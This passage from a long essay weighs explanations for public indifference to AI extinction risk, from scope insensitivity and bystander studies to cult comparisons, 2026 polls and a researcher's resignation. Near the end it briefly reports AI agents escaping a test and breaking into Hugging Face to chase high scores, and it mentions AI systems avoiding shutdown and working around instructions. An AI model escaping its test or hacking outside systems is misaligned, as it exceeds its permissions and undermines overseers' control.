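Yudkowsky (2008) looked for an explanation in experiments on other topics. His chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, drafted at the Singularity Institute by August 2006, was an early attempt to apply the psychology of judgement to existential risk.

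One of the biases he described is scope insensitivity, in which people's concern for a problem hardly changes with its size. In an experiment by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The group that believed the nets would save 2,000 birds a year offered $80 on average, the group that believed they would save 20,000 offered $78, and the group that believed they would save 200,000 offered $88.

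A common explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and the amount they offer to pay depends on how that picture makes them feel. They may also be paying for the satisfaction of helping, or offering what they would spend on the environment in general.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with different goods. Residents of Toronto would pay only a little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. People in four western American states would pay just 28 per cent more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. In a study of risks to human life from chlorinated drinking water, making the risk 600 times larger only quadrupled what people would pay, from $3.78 to $15.23. In another study, a tenfold increase in the number of lives saved had no effect on what people would pay. The strength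 of the pattern varies between studies, and most measured what people said they would pay, which may differ from what they would actually pay.

The experiment about the city of a million people comes closer than any other in this literature to testing scope insensitivity on extinction. It suggests that the bias is real, since people lowered their threshold once they had a smaller disaster for comparison, but also that correcting the bias does little to end indifference, at least within one online survey.

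Psychic numbing is a closely related idea about how people value lives. According to Yudkowsky, a 1997 paper by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found evidence that people perceive numbers of deaths on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, each tenfold increase adds the same amount of concern, so going from 10 million deaths to 100 million feels no worse than going from 10 to 100. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi said that he would risk his life for one suffering man, but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a 100 million".

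The drinking-water study fits this account, but Yudkowsky gives no figures from the 1997 paper and mentions no attempt to repeat it. It is harder to say whether numbing explains attitudes to extinction. In the 2024 American sample, people rated the badness of extinction at 5.6 on average, where 7 meant "extremely bad". This could reflect numbing, but it could equally reflect the sincere views of the quarter of participants who said that extinction would be neither good nor bad.

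The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it sounds bizarre. Of the explanations for indifference, it has the weakest evidence, although it seems a natural one for the reception of the Singularity, which sounded extremely strange to most people in 2000. Yudkowsky's chapter has no section on it, and neither team that studied beliefs about extinction tested it. The availability heuristic, in which people judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall examples, is better documented and could explain some of the same indifference, since nobody can remember an extinction of humanity. Researchers could test the role of absurdity fairly easily by describing the same probability and number of deaths to two groups, attributing them to a pandemic for one group and to AI for the other.

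### A room filling with smoke

The other bias Yudkowsky emphasised comes from social psychology. In the late 1960s, Bibb Latané and John Darley had people sit in a room while smoke came in under a door. Of those who sat alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent of cases. When one unsuspecting person sat with two of the experimenters' accomplices, who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent reported it.

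The result for groups of three is more surprising than it looks. If each of them had behaved as people do alone, and independently of the others, somebody would have reported the smoke about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³).

Psychologists usually give two reasons. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less pressure to act because somebody else might. The other is pluralistic ignorance. People often cannot tell whether something is an emergency, so they glance at others to see how they are reacting. Because everyone tries to look calm while glancing around, they all see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong. Selfishness is a poor explanation for the smoke experiment, because the people in the room were apparently in danger themselves.

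People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why more people weren't doing something about an existential risk if it was real. He replied that one reason might be that everyone was asking the same question and waiting for others to react first.

This is a clever suggestion, but the experiment differs greatly from the situation it is meant to explain. Its participants had a few minutes to respond and could see one another, whereas people have had decades to think about AI and can read the arguments for themselves. Yudkowsky cites no repetition of the smoke experiment, but he describes another in which someone appeared to have an epileptic seizure. A single bystander helped 85 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent when there were five.

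Pluralistic ignorance also explains indifference in 2008 better than in 2026. If people are inactive because everyone around them looks calm, visible alarm should make them act, and by late 2026 even the leaders of some AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown. Diffusion of responsibility could persist despite this alarm. In the 2024 survey by Coleman and colleagues, participants rated how much different actors could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave governments 5.8, companies 4.9 and ordinary citizens 3.0. People who expect governments to act may be passing on responsibility, as the bystanders did, or they may be right that governments have the most power to reduce the risk.

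#### Tested and inferred links

Yudkowsky acknowledged in his chapter that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet. There is some now, but it is mostly about extinction in general. Researchers have tested whether people overlook the future, and whether a comparison of scale or training in expected value changes their priorities. In those experiments, AI was at most one example in a list that also included nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. The idea that numbing, absurdity and bystander inaction lead to indifference about AI is therefore an inference.

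Later writing has mostly repeated these inferences. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) applies known biases to a list of dangers that includes AI, without new experiments. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews biases chosen for their "perceived relevance to alignment". That is a sensible way to organise a review, but it isn't evidence that those biases affect anyone's view of AI.

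Explaining indifference by bias also assumes that indifference is an error. Yudkowsky warned his readers about this and advised them to address an opponent's factual mistakes before discussing their psychology. "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" he asked. Critics could also find reasons in the same chapter to distrust the advocates, who are as capable of overconfidence as anyone else. Yudkowsky admitted there that he had once put the chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025 at 90 per cent, an estimate he had come to consider "complete gibberish".

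### Experts who don't know the arguments

Some people may be indifferent because they have never come across the arguments. This is a reasonable guess about the general public, and it might also be true of people who build AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers.

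Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. The survey asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of the concept at all, which is too low. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

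The people who knew less were also less worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AIs, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

That may be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The direction of cause is also unclear, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, and some participants do so for a living. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts,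 so a sceptic could argue just as plausibly that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong opinions may have been the most likely to do so.

Field also ran an experiment that bears on cause more directly. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random: Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy's warning about powerful technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the readings had no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed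 a modest change. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a few pages are enough to convert a typical sceptic.

Even experts who accept that there is a problem may give it little weight. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, and much of the public takes a similar position on extinction.

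A comparison of experts with voters also counts against the idea that people are indifferent mainly because they are uninformed. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 possible harms from AI. The voters, who presumably knew less about AI, rated the harms as more likely and more severe than the experts did, and a larger share of them wanted development to slow down. The experts who responded were a small minority of the 8,000 researchers invited, but if they are roughly representative, many voters were already more worried than the specialists.

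### The case for leaving it to others

The best defence of indifference starts with how little one person can do. In 2026, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries that self-driving trucks will take his job, told reporters following up on a poll, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He is probably right. Advocates can reply that small contributions add up if a million people make them, but that works only if those people know which contribution to make. Most cannot do technical research, and someone who wants to donate must choose between organisations that disagree about whether to make AI companies safer from the inside or stop them.

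People also have other duties. A parent or a nurse can see whom they are helping and whether the help works. Most moral traditions allow people to give special weight to their families, patients and neighbours, and someone who spends their spare time volunteering at a local food bank is not indifferent to suffering. Even a person who gives strangers equal weight may prefer a cause with measurable results to one where nobody can tell whether a donation has reduced the risk, increased it or had no effect.

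Experts also disagree about the risk. Field notes that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent AI researchers, puts it at effectively zero. A layperson has no obvious way to decide between them. Reading the arguments takes a lot of time, and Field's survey shows that many professionals have not read them either.

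Together these are good reasons for an ordinary person not to change careers or give away their savings, but weaker reasons to ignore the subject altogether. Disagreement among experts doesn't make a danger small. If one engineer says a bridge will collapse and another says it is perfectly safe, the sensible response is to want an inspection. Supporting a politician who promises to investigate the risk takes little effort and puts pressure on governments, which people themselves consider the most capable of reducing it. These reasons also don't excuse legislators or company executives, who have influence and whose duties include addressing the risk.

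Leaving a problem to the authorities can also go wrong. The forum post *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk* describes a study in which people were more inclined to avoid learning about a problem, and to trust existing institutions to handle it, when it seemed larger and more complex. The application to existential risk is the poster's own. If it is correct, people would delegate most readily when they know least about whether anyone is working on the problem. Politicians, meanwhile, may see that voters rank the issue low and conclude that it can wait.

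### Worried voters with other priorities

Polls from the 2026 American election campaign show that concern about AI can be widespread without being a priority. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

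Many voters also accept the advocates' central claim in some form. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in which 60 to 65 per cent of those in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival. One of the two organisations behind the survey campaigns for strict AI regulation, and a claim worded as "could eventually" is easy to agree with. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore the danger mainly because it sounds absurd.

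Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44 per cent of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 per cent for the economy, the top issue. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, just below gun policy. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54 per cent called AI very important, compared with 34 per cent of supporters of Republican candidates. In Pew's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of adults said they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, while 73 per cent said the same about the price of food and consumer goods and 74 per cent about the price of petrol and energy.

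AI ranked much higher in Chapman University's annual survey of what Americans fear, which included questions about AI for the first time in 2026. Fear that AI would harm the political process came third, at 51.9 per cent, just ahead of fear that a loved one would become seriously ill. Fear that it would harm the economy came seventh, according to a report on the survey by the Bengali-language outlet Kishor Alo (2026). Neither question was about extinction. People can be very afraid of something and still vote on another issue, such as the price of petrol, particularly if they think a politician can do something about that issue.

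Voters' main concerns in the November election were the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. AI was not on that list, but one part of it, the building of data centres, did affect votes.

In an NBC News exit poll that Nazzaro and Frazin cite, 23 per cent called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Three-quarters would oppose a new one in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported large majorities against local data centres. Campaigners linked this opposition to energy bills and fear of losing jobs, so it does not show support for the advocates' case about superintelligence. But the same voters who seemed indifferent to AI as a danger to humanity were willing to act on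 it when it might raise their bills and a local ballot or a candidate's promise gave them a way to stop it.

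## Comparisons with religion, cults and science fiction

Some people respond to the advocates' argument by comparing it to something else. The best-known comparison is the phrase "rapture of the nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when God will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer. The joke is that engineers who stopped believing in God now expect a computer to save them. The science fiction writers Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the phrase as the title of a comic novel in 2012.

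Small groups have announced the end of the world many times, and they have always been wrong. They believed it partly because the story is attractive. In it, history is about to end, suffering and death will end with it, and a few people already know. If the Singularity is attractive in the same way, that may be enough to explain why people believe in it, whether or not they have good evidence.

### Carrico, Horgan and Geraci

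Dale Carrico, a rhetorician, attacked what he called "superlative" futurism on his blog. In the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a reader sympathetic to the Singularity Institute listed what they took to be Carrico's views. According to this list, Carrico thought enthusiasts promise things that will almost certainly never exist, such as immortality and an economy without scarcity. He also thought they neglect politics and give too little weight to the doubts of mainstream scientists. The reader understood him to regard Singularitarians as religious cultists who believe in end times, superhuman beings and an escape from the flesh.

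The reader agreed with a surprising amount of this, including that true immortality was out of reach and that some AI developers had for years made extreme predictions that were visibly wrong. But the reader thought one could compare environmentalism or socialism to religion just as easily, and that people would still have to examine the substance.

John Horgan, the journalist who later interviewed Yudkowsky, was the token sceptic at the 2008 Singularity Summit. That year he wrote that engineers and scientists should help to solve the world's problems "rather than indulging in escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies like the Singularity". He repeated the sentence and stood by it in *The Singularity Cult* (2025).

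Critics who call the Singularity "escapist" are questioning its believers' motives. Horgan thinks that Singularitarians are too smart to worship God, so they worship technology and hope it will let them live forever. The charge that the Singularity is "pseudoscientific" is about evidence. When Kurzweil showed the summit charts of accelerating progress, Horgan replied that science had made little or no progress against cancer and schizophrenia and did not know how brains make minds. This is a good reply to Kurzweil, who expects progress in nearly every field. It is weaker against I. J. Good, whose argument only requires machines to become better than people at designing machines, which they could do without curing any disease.

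By 2025 Horgan no longer found the subject funny. ChatGPT had surprised him, and some of the richest men in the world had adopted versions of the Singularity idea and grown close to President Trump. He accused them of neglecting people alive today. His main targets were businessmen such as Sam Altman and Jeff Bezos, who want to build superintelligence or settle space, so much of his criticism doesn't apply to campaigners who want to stop them.

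Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, offers the most careful version and calls the movement "Apocalyptic AI". *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises his account. He compared the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation, and found the same structure in both. In Apocalyptic AI, the world is divided in two, with mind and software on one side and body and hardware on the other. People feel alienated because their brains learn slowly and their bodies die, but they will enter a glorious new world by leaving their bodies and uploading their minds into machines. The timetables are also similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its destruction, while in Apocalyptic AI, technology creates a paradise on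 Earth before machines replace biological life.

Geraci and Robinson say that people who promote such a future "have engaged in religious work". They mean this as a description. An idea with religious origins can still be true. Neither Geraci's four features nor his timetable shows whether machines will become smarter than people.

### Prophecy, salvation, an elect and a founder

Geraci based his account mainly on two authors who expected and welcomed the Singularity. The comparison fits less well for the people who tried to influence its outcome, a different but overlapping group.

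Singularity advocates did make predictions, and both Vinge and Yudkowsky gave dates. But unlike most prophets, Yudkowsky later called his own estimate gibberish, and his *Singularitarian Principles* told followers not to treat the Singularity as destiny or prophecy. This rule shows that the advocates had seen the danger by 2000, though some may still have broken it.

Salvation is a closer match, at least for the early years. In 2001 Yudkowsky still looked to superintelligence to save people from extinction and old age. MIRI now expects superintelligence to kill everyone and asks people not to build it, so the comparison no longer fits its view well. Defenders of the comparison can answer that apocalypses also include damnation. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, argues in the same symposium that anxiety lies behind both the hopeful and the fearful visions. She may be right, but a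 comparison that covers both salvation and damnation will fit almost any prediction with very high stakes, including a warning about nuclear war.

Nor does the case for reducing risk depend on uploading, since Bostrom's argument also works with biological people.

The Rapture saves only the faithful, whereas Yudkowsky's principle of globalism ruled out any such private escape. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had warned about it. Advocates are more open to the charge that they believe only an intellectual elite can save everyone else. Carrico's reader wrote that the Singularity Institute would probably fail unless it attracted a large part of "the world's best relevant brainpower". Another commenter, jimf, asked whether the reader realised "how much like cultspeak this sounds".

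The Singularity Institute had an unusually dominant founder in Yudkowsky, who helped set it up, named its goal and wrote the principles of the wider movement, including that members should need no leader. Jimf used a definition from a book about gurus, in which a cult is a group whose leader can't be challenged and is considered infallible by everyone in it. The reader replied by naming nine prominent figures, from Kurzweil to Bostrom, who often criticised one another's ideas. By that definition, the movement as a whole was not a cult. It is even less of one now, because MIRI and the safety researchers at AI companies disagree about whether those companies should exist.

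A small circle inside a movement can still behave like a cult. Jimf, a hostile commenter, recalled a programmer close to the institute who wrote on a mailing list in 2004 that he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to code an AI. According to Jimf, nobody on the list seemed to find this outrageous. If the recollection is accurate, these people no longer understood how hard their project was.

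### "Sci-fi"

Geraci and Robinson point out that Good advised readers to take science fiction seriously in the paper that introduced the intelligence explosion. Vinge also wrote science fiction. Jimf thought the genre had distorted the advocates' idea of what an AI would be like, and quoted a novel whose machines have no survival instinct and cannot hold contradictory beliefs. In September 2026 Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told reporters that the arguments for AI doom were "sci-fi" and appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking". Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes him and reports that he also thinks these arguments help AI companies recruit.

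Novelists choose exciting plots, so they would write about robot rebellions whether or not one was likely. Their novels are therefore not evidence that a rebellion will happen. They aren't evidence against one either, since Jules Verne wrote about a trip to the Moon a century before anyone made one.

Fiction can mislead people about probability. A story with vivid details feels more believable than a bare claim, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. If advocates describe how an AI would kill everyone, critics can call it science fiction, and if they don't, critics can say there is nothing to examine. Advocates can address both objections by presenting a scenario as one example of many, and by arguing separately for the general claim that a much more capable system with the wrong goals would find some way to kill everyone.

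### What a debunking argument can show

Critics who call the Singularity a religion for engineers are making a debunking argument: they claim that a belief deserves no trust because of what caused people to hold it. Such arguments can be good, but they prove less than the people who use them usually want.

When you learn that somebody believes a claim, you can update its odds by multiplying them by the probability that this person would believe it if it were true, then dividing by the probability that they would believe it if it were false. If you think a claim about AI has a 10 per cent chance of being true, your starting odds are 1 to 9. The table shows what you should think after meeting a believer, using invented numbers for three kinds of person.

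| The believer | Would believe it if true | Would believe it if false | Ratio | Your new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence fairly well | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Partly wants it to be true | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Would believe it regardless | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

A complete debunking shows that someone would believe a claim whether or not it was true. Your estimate of the claim's probability then returns to what it was before you learned of their belief, and no lower. To argue from their belief that the claim is false, a critic would have to show that these people are more likely to believe it if it is false than if it is true. That could be true of people who enjoy contradicting experts, but a wish to live forever wouldn't have that effect.

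The number of believers also matters less than it seems. Two people who reached the top row independently would multiply the odds by nine, but if one merely persuaded the other, the ratio for the pair may still be about three. Critics who describe the advocates as a close-knit social circle have a fair point, because the beliefs of a hundred people who read the same websites don't count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

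None of this affects the arguments themselves. Even if Good proposed the intelligence explosion because he longed for a machine god, designing machines would still be an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would be better at designing machines.

People who cannot check the arguments themselves are an important exception. Clever people who badly want a conclusion to be true will search until they find a persuasive argument for it, even if the conclusion is false. Someone who can't tell a sound technical argument from one that only sounds good therefore learns little more from hearing the argument than from hearing that its author believes the conclusion.

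Critics who dismiss a belief about the Singularity by pointing to its psychological cause need a cause that fits the belief. A longing for immortality might explain why Kurzweil expects to live forever, but critics of MIRI need a different cause, such as anxiety or a wish to feel important, to explain why someone would expect everyone to die.

Advocates debunk their critics in turn. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, the British futurist David Wood helps both sides by first listing his own side's faults. What he calls the "Singularity Shadow" includes certainty about dates, certainty that the outcome will be good (or bad), hype, complacency about risk, and hostility to all regulation. He says critics seize on these exaggerations and conclude that they can ignore the whole idea. He is right that this is a mistake, because an enthusiast's unreliability doesn't settle whether the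 idea is true, as the bottom row of the table explains. But the mistake is unsurprising, since most of the people who make it can judge the idea only by its advocates.

Wood then claims that many critics are afraid of death and cannot bear the thought that AI might wipe out or replace humanity. He says they clutch at any argument that it won't, such as the idea that somebody could just pull out the power cord. Others, he says, want the human mind to be too special for a machine to match, because that leaves room for a soul. He offers no survey or experiment to support these claims. Since Horgan uses the fear of death to explain why people believe in the Singularity and Wood uses it to explain why they don't, it doesn't help much in deciding who is biased.

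### When failed apocalypses count

In April 2018, a group of scholars met in a marquee on a lawn in Bedford, England, to discuss AI and the apocalypse. The lawn belonged to the former Panacea Society, a religious community whose members had believed it was the site of the Garden of Eden. According to Geraci and Robinson, the society's beliefs began with Joanna Southcott, who died in 1814 after announcing that she would bear a holy child. An autopsy showed that she wasn't pregnant. A century later, followers of Mabel Barltrop decided that she was the child. The society's last member died in 2012, still waiting for Jesus to return.

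Critics who call the advocates a cult are comparing them to groups like the Panacea Society. More recently, the American ecologist Guy McPherson wrongly predicted that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. The question is whether the Panacea Society and McPherson belong in the advocates' reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is.

Every prediction of human extinction has failed so far, but this is poor evidence of safety because anyone alive to check would find only failures, however dangerous the world was. Predictions of events that people would survive, such as the return of Christ, are more useful to count because people would see if one came true.

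The comparison is fairest for someone who knows nothing about the advocates except that they sincerely expect the world to end. Suppose 200 such groups have all been wrong. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for estimating from a short record, adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives the next group a 1 in 202 chance of being right. Evidence that is twenty times more likely if the group is right than if it is wrong would raise that chance to about 9 per cent.

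The comparison with Barltrop's followers is less fair when it comes to methods. They relied on revelation, which has a terrible record, while the advocates rely on arguments about how machines learn and on experiments with existing systems. The arguments may be bad and the experiments misleading, but they should then be compared with other technical forecasts. Ioan Marc Jones, a critic of the AI industry, lists several failed ones in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026). Bill Gates predicted in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. These are good reasons to distrust dates from technology executives. But Jones lists only failures, so his list can't show how often such forecasts are right. A fair list would also include the physicists who warned in 1939 that a nuclear bomb might be possible.

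Science also differs from prophecy in how people respond when they are wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told reporters that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, or it starts to resemble a religious argument. The Bulgarian outlet Vesti carried her remarks in September 2026. Until superintelligence exists, nobody can test the claim that it would kill everyone. But people can test some of the supporting claims, for example that AI systems speed up AI research or work around their instructions. Advocates meet Khlaaf's standard if they say in advance which results would change their minds, rather than treating every result as confirmation.

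### O'Neil, Alexander and Hoffman

In 2017 three writers argued about whether critics have to discuss the advocates' claims. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs the blog mathbabe, started the argument with *Know Thy Futurist* in the Boston Review. She sorted futurists into four groups by whether they were optimists or pessimists and whether they believed in a singularity, and described each group's sex, race, wealth and politics. The optimistic believers, she wrote, were mostly young or middle-aged white men who had "never been oppressed". The group she favoured was mostly women, gay men and people of colour, and its members worried about computer systems that already discriminate against the poor. She wanted readers to understand the futurists' motives because she expected a political struggle over whose future would win.

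Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) that O'Neil never asked whether any of these people were right. He said she gave no reason to think a singularity would or would not happen. Her examples of Singularity technology included medical breakthroughs and the blood of young people, which he said have little to do with an intelligence explosion. He also objected that she treated the groups as enemies, although a recent conference at Asilomar, California, organised mainly by people concerned about superintelligence, had invited leading experts on algorithmic bias and called for work on both problems.

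Alexander was angriest about O'Neil's remark that, for the average person, a singularity would be no different from a world in which automated decisions already put them at a disadvantage. He answered that the difference would be that the average person would be dead if the singularity went badly. He compared her to Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman who published a novel in 1733 about letters from the twentieth century. Madden imagined no new technology, and his letter-writers wrote mostly about how bad Catholics were.

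Ben Hoffman, another blogger, at first sided with Alexander but changed his mind when he read O'Neil's article, which he thought was surprisingly good. He argued that the people around Alexander mostly say what they believe and act on it, but that many other people live among those who usually use abstract arguments to help one group compete against another. In Hoffman's view, listening open-mindedly to a clever stranger is a security risk for these people, like running unknown software, and it is safer for them to ask whose side the stranger is on.

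Hoffman's example from AI was OpenAI, then the best-known organisation concerned with AI risk. He thought that nearly every credible argument about AI risk implied that the mission OpenAI announced was the wrong one. Anyone who had used those arguments to predict how people worried about AI risk would act would have been badly mistaken. He concluded that advocates should stop taking offence at distrust and show that they deserve trust by making sacrifices that an insincere person would not make.

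Hoffman's argument is a reason to ignore the advocates, but not a reason to believe their opponents. People who completely distrust a speaker (the bottom row of the table) should keep the opinion they already had. O'Neil could fairly decline to discuss whether a singularity was coming, but when she said that it would make no difference to ordinary people, she made a claim about the future that Alexander was entitled to answer.

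### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In the thread, which LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes at length, he insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. He wrote that senior people sounded calm in the press but admitted in private that they were afraid.

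Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had more than 110 million views. Several people still working at the companies backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Within three days Zeteo had counted nine current or former AI company researchers, including Coxon, who had warned of the danger, and asked what had taken them so long.

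Others were less impressed. The Daily Wire called the episode hysteria. Jones called it "criti-hype", in which companies advertise their products' power by warning how dangerous they are. Fortune (2026) called it the first AI warning to go truly mainstream but complained that Coxon had not said what to do about it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, put the chance of AI ending humanity by 2030 at zero, according to *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti* in Forbes' Bosnian edition.

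The resignation is good evidence against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. A company might have its chief executive talk about danger to advertise its power, but it would hardly want an employee to quit and call it irresponsible. Coxon and his colleagues are therefore probably sincere, but they may still be wrong, since sincere people can belong in the bottom row. Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, a field that attracts people who are already worried. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, but he had moved to Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety. *'Gambling with our lives'* points out that Anthropic began when worried employees left OpenAI. Its senior staff may therefore have been worried from the start.

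These people also know things that outsiders don't. If their private experiments have frightened them, their fear deserves more weight than a stranger's, but the public needs to see the experiments to judge how much more. Coxon admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, and that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey.

The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and who doubted that AI would cause mass death. Their reactions to the warnings included "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian report of the interviews. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there found the new alarm exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence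 that models would inevitably pursue goals that led to human deaths.

Their laughter should be judged by the same test as Coxon's fear. People whose careers depend on AI have a reason to find its dangers funny whether or not the dangers are real, so the "Lol" deserves very little weight. Fraser's objection deserves more because someone could answer it with evidence. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a company that does safety research, thought that people joked partly because the warnings were so old. He said that employees of AI companies had not suddenly decided the previous week that AI would kill everyone.

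People also joke about dangers they know are real. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later briefly displayed a document on its website telling AI agents to get their high scores somewhere else, because there was no need to hack the platform.

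## Why people who claim a large moral task provoke hostility

Anyone who warns that most people are neglecting a danger to everybody implies that the listeners may be neglecting it too. Listeners who believe the warning and do nothing have to think a little worse of themselves, unless they can find a reason to think worse of the person who gave it. Some psychologists believe people often look for such a reason. If they are right, part of the hostility to the advocates protects the critics' self-respect and has little to do with AI.

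### People who refuse on principle

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reported four experiments on how people judge someone who refuses to do what they themselves have just done. In three of them, participants played detective and chose among three burglary suspects, two white and one Black. According to *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017), the experimenters gave the Black man a criminal record and no alibi so that he would look like the culprit.

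Participants who had accused him then read a form supposedly filled out by someone else in the study, and rated that person. The writer had either accused the same man or, as the "rebel", refused to choose because the task was offensive. In two of these experiments, some people rated the writer as observers, without having accused anyone themselves. In the remaining experiment, participants gave a speech against their own beliefs and judged someone who had refused to.

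The table gives the results in standard deviations. Most of them come from *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the paper. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.

| Experiment | Participants | Those who had gone along preferred the obedient person by | Observers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 60 | 1.19 (p = 0.02) | the rebel, by 0.72 (p = 0.03) |
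| Detective | 49 | 0.71 (p = 0.10) | the rebel, by 0.53 (p = 0.21) |
| Detective, men only | 117 | 0.61 (p = 0.02) | neither clearly |
| Detective, with an essay | about 67 | 0.96 (p = 0.001) | not tested |
| Later online repetition of the essay experiment | 75 | about 0.5 (p = 0.10) | not tested |

Monin and colleagues thought the rebel's refusal felt like an accusation. In the men-only experiment, participants who had gone along expected the rebel to dislike them, and this expectation statistically accounted for their dislike of him. In the essay experiment, some participants first wrote about a personal quality they valued and felt good about. They did not reject the rebel, presumably because they had less need to defend their self-image.

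The evidence is weaker than it looks. The review points out that several of the original p-values fall just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which would be unlikely in such small experiments. The online repetition was part of a large 2015 project that repeated studies from psychology journals, and it was counted as a failure. Participants still preferred the obedient person, but only about half as strongly as in the original. Monin objected that the replicators had not consulted him and had replaced an eight-minute essay with a short online question. That change could explain why the writing task made no difference, but not why participants who weren't given the task minded the rebel less than in the original.

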